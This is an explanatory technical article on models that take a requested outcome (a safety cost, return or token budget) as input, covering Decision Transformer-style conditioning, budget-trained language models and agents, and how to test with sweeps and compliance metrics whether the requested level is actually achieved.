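# Asking a model for a cost level, and checking whether it delivers

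## Asking a model for a cost level: the basic ideas

Some AI models take a desired outcome as one of their inputs. Along with a description of the situation, the user supplies a number, such as a total of safety violations, a quality score, a length in words, or a budget in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). The model should then behave so that the outcome meets the request. For example, a delivery robot might incur one point of safety cost for every second it spends too close to a pedestrian. Its operator wants a round with a cost of at most 10, and enters 10. The robot delivers every parcel but incurs a cost of 14.

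The 10 is the requested level and the 14 is the achieved level. Whether the gap is a fault depends on several questions. Did the 10 apply to this round, or to the average of many rounds? Would the operator have minded a 6? Should anything have stopped the robot at 10? How did the robot's makers turn "10" into an input?

### The decision problem behind the request

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical feedback. A policy is the rule that picks the next action from the current situation, often with some randomness. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one delivery round. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. In safety problems it also receives a cost, a number to keep low. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, and the costs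 add up to its total cost. An offline dataset is a fixed collection of recorded episodes. Engineers can train a policy from it without further trials, which avoids the risk of running a half-trained robot among pedestrians.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the operator's problem in its standard form:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_g(π) ≤ b

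Here π is the policy, J_r(π) its expected return, J_g(π) its expected total cost, and b the threshold. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for offline data fix b before training, so a new threshold requires a new training run. An outcome-conditioned model is meant to avoid this by training one policy for a range of thresholds and letting the operator choose b when using it.

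The word "expected" in this formula means that the limit applies to the average over episodes. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this guarantees nothing about any single episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions. Going left earns one point of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the average damage may not exceed c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) at every step. When c is 10, that probability is 10/11 and the average damage is exactly 10. But the damage exceeds 10 whenever the first eleven choices are all left, which happens with probability (10/11)^11, or about 35%. It reaches 14 or more in about a quarter of episodes, so a single episode that ends at 14 is hardly evidence that the policy violates the formula.

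*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both the usual version and a stricter one, which requires the total to stay within the threshold with probability 1. Under the stricter version, the best policy in the example would go left exactly ten times and stop. An operator who says "at most 10" probably means this version. For most of the offline methods discussed here, the stated goal concerns the average total instead.

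### Three ways to turn a number into an input

In hindsight labelling, an engineer computes the actual cost of each recorded episode, attaches it as a label, and trains a model to predict the recorded actions from the situation and the label. A round that cost 14 is useful training data even if it is a poor example of careful driving, because it shows exactly how to drive a round that costs 14. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) builds its method on this observation. To request a cost of 10, the operator enters 10 as the label, and the model produces the kind of actions that went with a 10 in the records.

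*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with returns in place of costs. From the start, action a1 gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state whose only action gives −1, while action a2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The records then form a lookup table that lists a1 for a return of 2 in one step, a2 for a return of 1 in one step, and a1 for a return of 1 in two steps (2 − 1 = 1). In larger, realistic problems, a neural network replaces the table and fills in the cases missing from the records.

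The idea is fairly recent. Schmidhuber (2019) named it in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* because it takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action, whereas ordinary RL predicts rewards. Srivastava and colleagues ran the first experiments, and Kumar and colleagues developed much the same method concurrently. For text, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, had already put control codes in front of training passages. These codes included the star ratings of product reviews, so a user could request a review with a given rating. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the approach to offline datasets, using the network architecture that underlies language models. Liu and colleagues added a cost input two years later.

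A second route is to reward the model during training for meeting stated levels. Here the model does receive a request, acts on it, and earns more or less depending on the result. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, appended "Think for n tokens" to mathematics problems, with n varying from problem to problem, and paid the model as follows:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, else 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

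A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of training to agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns by calling software tools. Their budgets limit tokens, tool calls or steps. Under one of their simplest reward rules, a solved task earns 1 if the agent stayed within budget and 0 otherwise.

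The easiest way to ask for a cost level is to write it in the prompt of a general language model. Whether the model meets it depends on what the model learned about lengths and budgets in its earlier training, which may be little. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens of reasoning on average when the prompt asked for 256. Prompting and reward training can look identical to the user, who types a number in both cases.

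### One round, step by step

In most of these systems the number does not stay at 10. A Decision Transformer takes as input the return-to-go, the part of the return still left to collect from the current step onwards. The cost-to-go is the same thing for cost. In a recorded episode the engineer finds both by adding up the rest of the recording. During a live round nobody knows the rest, so the operator supplies the first value and a program subtracts whatever happens:

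return-to-go at the next step = return-to-go now − reward just received

cost-to-go at the next step = cost-to-go now − cost just incurred

Liu and colleagues illustrate the inputs with a return-to-go of 80 and a cost-to-go of 10, a request for 80 points of reward at no more than 10 points of cost. Suppose the delivery robot starts there. The policy picks an action, the robot carries it out, and the program registers a reward of 20 and a cost of 3. The return-to-go falls to 60 and the cost-to-go from 10 to 7. The next action then depends on the new situation, the recent steps, and a request that now reads "60 more, for 7". The rest of the round might go like this (the figures are invented, and each stretch of street counts as one step):

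| Stretch | Reward | Cost | Return-to-go afterwards | Cost-to-go afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 35 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 20 | −2 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The robot has met the requested return exactly but missed the requested cost by 4. The subtraction only changes an input to the network and does not itself prevent the robot from incurring more cost. After the third stretch, that input is −2. Step costs are never negative, so no recorded episode ever had a cost-to-go of −2, and the network has to extrapolate. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, where negative rewards can push the remaining requested return above any return the agent could still achieve. During evaluation, they clip the request to an estimate of the maximum return.

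The scheme remains in use. *CORMA* (2026), an offline safety method, describes the same two subtractions and sets the first cost-to-go to the safety budget. Lamb and colleagues write the total and the remaining budget into the text that the agent receives at every turn. Anthropic's Claude models have a version too. According to the documentation page *Task budgets*, the model receives a running countdown of the tokens left for its task. In the page's example, a budget of 100,000 tokens falls to about 95,000 after a first turn of 5,000, then to about 88,200 after a second turn in which the model reads a tool result of 2,800 tokens and generates another 4,000.

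### A target or a limit

Suppose the robot had finished with 6. It missed by 4 if the 10 was a target to match, but it succeeded if the 10 was a limit not to exceed, and the round was quite possibly better than one with a cost of 10.

The operator means the requested cost as a limit, but hindsight labelling teaches the model to treat it as a target, because each training episode is labelled with its exact cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the key weakness of simply adding a cost input. Such training pushes the model to match the requested return and the requested cost in the same way, although the operator wants as much return as possible and only a ceiling on cost. A robot that always hit a cost of exactly 10 would also satisfy a limit of 10. But if its costs scatter evenly around 10, about half of its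 rounds break the limit, and interpreting the request more accurately as a target of 10 would not change that share.

Schmidhuber already had a partial remedy, an additional yes-or-no input that switches the command from "obtain this much reward" to "obtain more than this much". The training examples for it are labelled with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward actually earned. For costs, the equivalent would be to label an episode that cost 6 with "at most 10". In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained policies on commands that state the desired relation between a number and the return. This worked, though only in two very small settings: a bandit problem (a repeated choice among a few options) and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

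With a training reward, the designer can build the distinction into the formula. The formula above, which Aggarwal and Welleck used for the model they call L1-Exact, penalises a miss in either direction. For a second model, L1-Max, they changed it:

reward = (1 if correct, else 0) × clip(α × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply it changes with length. A correct answer exactly at the limit scores 0.5, a shorter one scores up to 1, and a longer one falls towards 0. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. So even here, a correct answer slightly over the limit scores higher than a wrong answer within it. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this partly because a sharp cutoff would have given the model too little signal to learn from. The "maximum" in the model's name is therefore a strong preference rather than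 a strict limit.

### Advisory budgets and hard caps

Limits also differ in what happens when the model reaches them. An advisory budget is a number given to the model as input, and the model may exceed it. A hard cap is a mechanism outside the model that stops it at the limit. Anthropic offers both. It describes its task budget as a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would do more damage than finishing it. The max_tokens setting is a hard cap that cuts off the output.

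The task budget covers the whole task, which may take many requests to the model, while max_tokens applies to each request separately. A task of ten requests can therefore stay under max_tokens every time and still exceed its budget. Anyone who needs to cap the total has to add up the tokens across requests and stop the loop when the sum reaches the cap.

A hard cap also controls only the cost level, not whether the parcels are delivered. In the round above, a cap that stops the robot once its cost passes 10 would stop it on the third stretch, with the last parcels still on board. If the mechanism checks the cost only at the end of each stretch, the total will already be 12 when it stops the robot. To keep the total from passing 10, it would have to block an action before the robot takes it, which requires predicting the action's cost. Capping tokens is easier because they arrive one at a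 time and a program can count them.

### What imitation leaves unchecked

With hindsight labelling there is a further difficulty, and it lies in the training objective itself. For each recorded step the model pays a penalty of

−log π(recorded action | situation, return-to-go, cost-to-go, recent steps)

which is small when the model gives the recorded action a high probability. The labels are true by construction, because the engineer computed them from the very episodes they describe. At no point does the model receive a request, act on it, and have the result compared with the request. A good score on this objective is compatible with a bad miss on cost. The penalty averages over all steps, whereas most of the cost of a round may come from a few seconds at one crossing. A robot that imitates the records almost everywhere and misjudges the crossing has a low average penalty and a high total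 cost.

The problem can remain even when the policy acts during training, as it does in the method of Kumar and colleagues. The algorithm draws a target value, runs the policy with that target as input, and then relabels every step with the value actually observed. If the robot is given a target of 10 and achieves 14, the episode goes into the training data as a correct example of 14. This wastes no data, and the new episode may well improve the model's behaviour near 14, but the objective includes no penalty for missing the 10. The reward that Aggarwal and Welleck used for L1-Exact would have penalized the same miss directly.

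The choice of episodes can widen the gap even when every label is correct. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the best episodes in the training memory because they mainly want high returns, and they warn that the trained agent may not reliably obey commands for low returns.

Wachi and colleagues plotted requested cost against achieved cost for trained Constrained Decision Transformers, the cost-conditioned policies of Liu and colleagues. If the two costs always matched, the points would lie on the diagonal. Some policies exceeded the requested cost and so broke the limit, some stayed well below it and were needlessly cautious, and some did both, depending on the level requested.

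## Measuring whether the request was met

Wachi and colleagues plot achieved cost against requested cost. The same kind of plot works for any model that takes a number as input. The tester only has to run the model many times and measure its output, without access to its internals.

### Running the sweep

The tester chooses a grid of requested levels that covers the range in which the model will work. At each level, the tester runs the model many times on varied situations or prompts and records the level achieved in every run. The results are plotted with the requested level on the horizontal axis and the achieved level on the vertical axis, so the line y = x marks perfect agreement. Points above the line are overshoots and points below it are undershoots. If the requested level is an upper limit, only the overshoots are violations. The plot should show individual runs as well as the mean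 at each level, because the mean can fall on the line even when the runs are scattered far above and below it.

Yang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* for simulated robots that hop, walk and run. They requested returns from the lowest to the highest in the benchmark, in steps of 100, and ran 30 episodes at each. Spacing requests evenly matters for text too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that users often ask for a text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for one that is more formal and shorter. A test set drawn from chat logs would barely cover the rarer request, so they sample goals uniformly.

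Any hard cap has to be off during the sweep. If a program stops the robot at a cost of 10, no run can go far beyond 10, and the plot shows how well the program works rather than the model. Lamb and colleagues therefore let their agents run past the budget when measuring compliance. They also tested budgets not used in training, some between the training budgets and some outside their range, since a model may work at the six levels it was trained on and fail at a seventh.

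The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know. An estimated compliance rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. With 30 runs and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, which is tolerable for a rough curve. Rare violations are much harder to find. A policy that breaks the limit in one run out of ten still has a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a violation, and ruling out a violation rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 runs without a violation.

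### Ten runs at one level

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten rounds with a requested cost of 10. The numbers are invented.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| All parcels delivered | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Write r for the requested level, aᵢ for the achieved level in run i, and n for the number of runs. Two measures treat the request as a target:

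mean error = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − r)

mean relative error = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − r| / r

The mean cost here is 9.6, so the mean error is −0.4. The policy satisfies a limit of 10 on average cost over these ten rounds, although three of them went over 10, by 3, 4 and 5 points. The mean relative error is much larger, at 28%, because it uses absolute values, which do not cancel. But it counts the round that cost 6 as heavily as the round that cost 14, which makes little sense if the 10 was a limit.

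For limits, Lamb and colleagues divide the cost C of each run by its budget B and build the other measures on that ratio:

normalised cost = C / B

compliance rate = share of runs with C/B ≤ 1

mean overspend = average of C/B − 1 over the runs with C/B > 1

within-budget success = share of runs with C/B ≤ 1 in which the model also solves the task

In the example, seven of the ten rounds were compliant, so the compliance rate is 70%. Five of those seven delivered everything, so the within-budget success is 50%. The mean overspend is 40%.

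Each of these measures can mislead when reported alone. A robot that never leaves the depot delivers nothing but has a compliance rate of 100%. Mean overspend can rise when a policy improves. If retraining brought rounds 8 and 9 under the limit, only the round that cost 15 would remain in the average, which would rise from 40% to 50%. Within-budget success scores a failed round as zero whether it cost 6 or 60. This hardly matters for a token budget with a hard cap, where the operator gets exactly the within-budget successes, but it matters a great deal for a safety cost, because delivering the parcels doesn't reduce the harm to a pedestrian.

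The policy's success rate also depends on whether deliveries that went over budget count. The robot delivered every parcel in eight of the ten rounds, so its raw success rate is 80%. Its within-budget success rate is 50%, which is what an operator who enforces the limit would see, assuming that enforcement doesn't change the robot's behaviour before the cutoff.

### Several levels together

A different robot, also invented, has these mean costs at five requested levels:

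| Requested cost | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean achieved cost | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

Each higher request leads to a higher cost, and every request fails, by between 5 and 25 points. Two measures describe how the achieved level moves with the request. With K levels, r_k for the k-th request and a_k for the mean achieved there, they are

slope = Σ (r_k − r̄)(a_k − ā) / Σ (r_k − r̄)²

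rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / (K(K² − 1))

Here r̄ and ā are averages over the levels, and d_k is the difference between the rank of a request and the rank of its result (the formula assumes no ties). The robot's rank correlation is 1, the best possible value. Its slope is 0.5, so requesting ten more points of cost produces only five more. Its mean error is +15.

Chang and colleagues object to ranking scores because such scores can treat quite different responses as equal. They instead measure the absolute distance between request and result, and split it into miscalibration and side effects. A correct order still has some practical value. An operator who has seen the table and wants a cost of 40 can enter 20, though the table doesn't help an operator who wants 10.

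A slope of 1 is no guarantee either, since a robot that always lands 12 points above the request has one. Nor is a mean error of zero. A robot that ignores the request and always incurs a cost of 30 has errors of +20, +10, 0, −10 and −20 on this grid, and they cancel. The root mean squared error (RMSE) prevents the cancelling:

RMSE = √( (1/K) Σ (a_k − r_k)² )

The RMSE ranks the robot that ignores every request above the one that orders them all correctly, with errors of 14.1 and 16.6 respectively. Their slopes, 0 and 0.5, give the opposite order. Yang and Zhang use the RMSE as their measure of alignment, with one achieved score per requested level. If that score were the average over episodes, a policy whose episodes alternate between 5 and 15 on a request of 10 would look perfect.

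Dividing the error by the requested value can also reverse a comparison. *MatterGPT* (2024) describes a model that generates crystal structures with a requested band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity. The relative error was around 50% for a request of 1 electronvolt (eV) and slightly above 30% for requests of 2, 3 and 4 eV. The absolute error was therefore about 0.5 eV at the lowest request and more than 1.2 eV at the highest. The 1 eV request had the largest relative error but the smallest absolute error, and which of the two matters depends on what the material is for.

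### Testing only the most ambitious request

According to Yang and Zhang, the standard way to evaluate return-conditioned models is to request a very high return and report the score. This tests whether the model can perform well, but not whether it responds to the request, because a model that always pursues the highest return would behave the same way.

Their comparison of the Decision Transformer with two later methods, QT and QCS, shows how much this can matter. The later methods add a training signal that pushes each action towards a higher estimated value. The scores below are summed over nine datasets, where 100 is expert performance on each dataset. The RMSE is from the full sweep, averaged over the same datasets.

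| Method | Summed score at a high request | RMSE over the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 685.4 | 21.4 |
| QT | 808.6 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 812.3 | 32.8 |

QT and QCS are clearly better on the usual test but clearly worse at delivering what the user asked for. The contrast is extreme on one walking dataset, where QT scored 112.6 against the Decision Transformer's 108.1 but had an RMSE of 63.7 against 18.9. Yang and Zhang explain that the added signal tends to push the policy towards high-value actions whatever the request. QT is probably the better choice for someone who only wants the highest return, but the usual test would also lead someone who wants to set the return to choose QT, which would be the wrong choice for them.

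For costs, the lowest request is the most ambitious. A robot that moves slowly and incurs a cost of 5 whatever limit the operator enters will comply at 10 and at 50, so its compliance rate looks perfect at every level. Only the flat line on the plot shows that raising the limit won't make deliveries faster.

### Averaging over several limits

Suppose a robot makes equally many rounds under a limit of 10 and a limit of 50, and its mean costs are 16 and 40. Its average cost is 28 and the average limit is 30, so the pooled figures look fine even though its mean cost under the tight limit is well over that limit. Dividing each mean cost by its limit gives ratios of 1.6 and 0.8, and their average of 1.2 does expose the problem. But if the tester adds two generous limits at which the ratio is 0.6, the average drops to 0.9 and hides the problem again, although the robot has not changed.

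The same loophole exists in training. Lamb and colleagues warn that if constraints are pooled over budgets, a policy can break the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. Two of their training objectives therefore start from a separate constraint for every training budget b:

P(C/b > 1) ≤ δ for each b

where δ is the permitted rate of overspending. The corresponding rule for testing is to compute every measure separately at each limit and to report the worst level along with any average.

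Even the figure for a single limit is an average over tasks. Under the constraint above, a policy may exceed the limit on nearly all hard tasks if it rarely does so on easy ones and the overall rate stays below δ. An operator whose rounds are mostly long would need the compliance rate for long rounds, and a test on a typical mix of rounds could be badly misleading.

### Scoring with the source of the labels

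A program can count the achieved level for tokens or steps. Many other outcomes require a predictor or a simulation. If the same one labelled the training data, the test measures agreement with it. Suppose the robot's distance sensor overestimates distances in the rain. The recorded costs are then too low, and the model learns from them. If the same sensor scores the test, the measured costs may all match the requested ones while the robot passes closer to pedestrians than anyone requested.

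MatterGen, a model that generates materials, is a real example in which the final check was a laboratory measurement. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained it to produce crystal structures with requested properties. One of these is the bulk modulus, a material's resistance to uniform compression, measured in gigapascals (GPa). The labels for about 5,000 training structures came from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for calculating properties from the arrangement of atoms.

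Zeni and colleagues requested 50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa and generated 8,192 candidates at each level. They found 101 matches to experimentally known compounds absent from the training set and obtained DFT values for 95 of them. The mean absolute error against the request was 23 GPa and the RMSE was 32 GPa. This is a proper sweep over four levels, but DFT supplied both the training labels and the values used for scoring.

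They also chose four candidates for synthesis and succeeded with one, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆) generated for a request of 200 GPa. DFT gave 222 GPa for the generated structure, 22 GPa above the request. The laboratory estimate for the synthesised sample was at most 169 GPa, which is at least 31 GPa below the request.

The 169 needs some care. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* lists four measurements, 153.9, 167.2, 168.7 and 141.1 GPa. The researchers took the highest as their best estimate because the powder sample was probably not fully compact, which would lower the readings. That choice gives a gap of 16% from the request, in line with the paper's claim of a result within 20%. The mean of the four, 157.7 GPa, is 21% below the request. The instrument also did not measure the bulk modulus directly. It measured Young's modulus, which describes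 stiffness under stretching, and the researchers converted it with

K = Y / (3(1 − 2ν))

where K is the bulk modulus, Y is Young's modulus and ν is the Poisson ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They took ν = 0.30 from DFT, so the laboratory figure is not entirely independent of the method it is supposed to check. A ratio of 0.25 would bring the highest estimate below 140 GPa.

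A more serious problem is that the sample may not have been the requested compound. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the published X-ray data and found a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, with about 10% chromium oxide by weight as an impurity, whereas TaCr₂O₆ would have one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. Juelsholt believes the sample belongs to a family of compounds that researchers described in the early 1970s and that was well represented in MatterGen's training data. Juelsholt acknowledges that the new composition may also be wrong, because the instrument was not fully described. However, the original analysis assumed that the atoms do not vibrate at all, which is physically impossible.

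The 53 GPa difference between the DFT value and the laboratory estimate may therefore come from errors in DFT, the different composition, pores in the sample, or all of these. One sample can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that DFT overestimates stiffness by almost a third. MatterGen's band gap is a clearer example of a shared bias. According to the supplement, the requested value of 3 eV is a calculated one, from a version of DFT that underestimates the true gap. A crystal that scores exactly 3 eV should therefore have a larger gap in reality, and scoring it again with the same calculation would not reveal the difference.

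The danger grows when a design process searches for whatever the predictor accepts. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) tested a procedure for designing molecules that should fold into pseudoknots, shapes in which pairs of bonded units cross. The procedure succeeded on 43 of 60 targets according to the predictor it was optimising, but on only 1 of 60 when three predictors had to agree. The stricter test is very likely too strict, because the panel recovers only about 1% of native structures. The true number of working designs could lie almost anywhere between 1 and 43.

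Chang and colleagues reduce this risk for text by scoring with fixed rules, such as a word count or a readability formula. Otherwise, they note, an apparent steering error might be the scorer's error. A readability formula only approximates how hard people find a text, so they also checked whether a language model judge could detect the changes. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be to measure some rounds with a separate overhead camera, including a few in the rain.

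## Judging in advance whether conditioning can work

A sweep needs a trained model, but for models trained by hindsight labelling, an engineer can partly judge before training whether conditioning can work, using the records and some knowledge of how much the environment depends on chance. The calculation assumes perfect training, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, so adding data will not fix any fault it reveals.

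### What perfect training produces

Write β(a | s) for the probability that the recorded policy takes action a in situation s, and z for the requested outcome. Hindsight labelling trains the model to predict a from s and z. With perfect training, the model takes action a exactly as often as a appears among the recorded episodes that passed through s and ended with z. Bayes' rule turns this into

π(a | s, z) = β(a | s) × P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

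Here P(z | s) is the probability that a recorded episode ends with z once it has reached s, and P(z | s, a) is the same probability after action a. So the model's probability of taking an action is the recorded policy's probability multiplied by the factor by which that action changes the probability of the requested outcome. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula for requested returns. Bai and colleagues use it with z as a pair of return and cost. Wachi and colleagues write it with probability densities, for returns that vary continuously, and build on it to search for the request that works best.

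Two features of the formula cause most of the problems. It contains the probability of hitting z but no average cost, so it ignores how badly an action turns out when it misses. It also depends on how the recorded policy behaves, both through the factor β and through P(z | s, a), which assumes that the recorded policy chooses the remaining actions in the episode. If the recorded drivers were usually careless after a certain turn, a request for low cost gives that turn little weight, even if a careful driver could take it safely.

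### When luck produced the outcome

Suppose the delivery robot can take a safe road, which always costs 2, or a shortcut, which costs 0 nine times in ten and 30 otherwise. The records contain both equally often. For a requested cost of 0, the formula gives

P(0) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

π(shortcut | 0) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.45 = 1

When the operator requests a cost of 0, the robot always takes the shortcut, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the operator had requested 2, the robot would always have taken the safe road. Lowering the request from 2 to 0 therefore raises the average cost from 2 to 3, and one round in ten now costs 30. The model doesn't learn to associate this risk with a request for 0, because the unlucky rounds are labelled 30.

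Hardly anyone who asks for a low safety cost means that they need exactly 0 and that all misses are equally bad. For someone who did mean that, the policy would be right to take the shortcut, because only the shortcut can produce a cost of exactly 0, and it does so in 90% of rounds.

"At most" labels don't solve the problem. If the operator requests "at most 2", the safe road always qualifies and the shortcut qualifies nine times in ten, so the robot takes the safe road with probability 1/1.9, or 53%. Its expected cost is about 2.5, and it stays within the limit in 95.3% of rounds, compared with 95% in the records. Training with a reward for meeting the request would do better here, because it also counts the unlucky rounds. If the penalty is the distance from 0, the average penalty is 2 for the safe road and 3 for the shortcut.

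In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give a gambling example with three actions that appear equally often in the records. One always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the episodes that returned 1, two thirds used the reliable action and one third used the gamble. A policy asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so it averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

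Sometimes a different request avoids the problem, as a request for 2 does on the robot's two roads. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which no request works. With one choice of numbers, a good action returns 1 with probability 90% but makes up 10% of the records, while a bad action returns 1 with probability 10% and makes up the other 90%. Both return 0 otherwise. When asked for 1, the policy weights each action by its share of the records times its probability of returning 1. Both weights are 0.09, so the policy picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return on record is 0, and requesting it makes the policy choose the bad action almost every time.

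Paster and colleagues prove that, for any request that occurs in the records, a perfectly trained policy meets it in every run if and only if the requested outcome carries no information about chance events. That is, given the situations and actions so far, knowing that the episode ended with that outcome must not change the probability of the next situation. A cost of 2 passes this test, but a cost of 0 fails because it reveals that the shortcut went well that day.

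The theorem suggests a check that needs only the records. An engineer could train two models to predict the next situation, giving just one of them the episode's final cost as an extra input. If that model predicts better, luck contributes to the cost, and conditioning on the raw cost is risky.

The standard benchmarks rarely expose this weakness because, as Paster and colleagues point out, their simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. A good result on them is weak evidence that conditioning will work for a robot moving among pedestrians. Conditioning is much more likely to work for text length, since the model produces every word itself. An agent that waits for search results or test runs has less control over its total cost.

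### Conditioning on averages

Schmidhuber reserved the plain method for deterministic environments and proposed using expected returns in others, as Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues note in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This is easy for the two roads. The engineer labels every shortcut round with 3, the shortcut's average cost, and every safe round with 2. A request for 2 now leads to the safe road and a request for 3 to the shortcut. No episode is labelled 0 any more, which is correct because no policy has an expected cost of 0.

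In larger problems nobody knows in advance which episodes to average together. Paster and colleagues developed a method, ESPER, that learns the grouping in three phases:

1. A network assigns each episode to a cluster. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the environment's next move.
2. A model estimates the average return of each cluster.
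3. A return-conditioned policy trains as usual, with these averages as labels in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, where the best possible average is 1, the Decision Transformer reached −0.02 at its best request and ESPER reached 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the Decision Transformer reached 0.57 and ESPER 0.81. ESPER's win rate in that game also rose with the request, from about 30% to about 80%. The Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, which is consistent with a fault in the objective. In a third test, Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, ESPER scored 0.99. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's best score there as 0.8 in a table but as no more than 0.2 in the text, so the size of ESPER's gain is unclear.

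ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and the competition between its two networks makes it sensitive to training settings. The same data can be clustered in many ways, some of which work better than others. Even when everything works, the requested level is an average, so any single round may differ from it.

### Training again on the model's own runs

So far the records have come from a single policy. Methods such as upside-down RL instead train in several rounds. Each round runs the latest policy on many different requests, relabels the runs, and trains on them. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that each round amounts to an averaging step and a reweighting step. The averaging step pools all actions taken in a situation, whatever the policy was trying to achieve. The reweighting step applies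 the Bayes formula to this pool.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that reweighting alone never gives a result worse than the pool, as measured by a discounted probability of reaching the requested outcome. But the pool can be much worse for a given request than the model's existing policy for that request. In their two-task example, one round lowers the score by about 13%, and they prove that in some cases every further round makes the result worse.

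Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent is commanded to end in state 0 or state 1, with each command equally likely, and has one move. Each state has a matching action that leads to it with probability 0.6 and to the other state with probability 0.4. The best policy always picks the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time.

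If training starts from this best policy, the pool contains both actions equally often because the commands are balanced. Reweighting then favours the matching action by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.4, so the new policy picks it only 60% of the time. One round of training therefore lowers the success rate from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Further rounds leave it at 52% because the pool stays balanced, and a larger sample does not help.

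Eysenbach and colleagues propose to undo the averaging. They train a second model to imitate the pool without seeing any request, and use it as a divisor:

new policy(a | s, z) ∝ old policy(a | s, z) × conditioned model(a | s, z) / pool model(a | s)

In the two-state example, the ratio on the right favours the matching action by 0.6 to 0.4 in every round, and this advantage now accumulates. A policy that starts from random choice picks the matching action 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 98% after ten.

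On an established set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction produced a median gain of only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues made the data less even, the median gain rose to 149% with a skewed distribution of actions and 62% with a skewed distribution of goals. In a small navigation task where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, the uncorrected method never learned a near-optimal route to the rarer goal. A company whose operators nearly always enter 10 would collect equally lopsided data, and should expect the most trouble at the levels they seldom enter.

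Anyone who cares about only one outcome also has a simpler option. If the policy always acts on the same request, there is nothing to average, and repeating the procedure with exact updates finds the best policy for that outcome. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes how several fields use this principle of imitating successful runs. In language-model training, for example, developers fine-tune a model on its own reasoning when it led to a correct answer. But a single definition of success doesn't help an operator who wants to vary the level.

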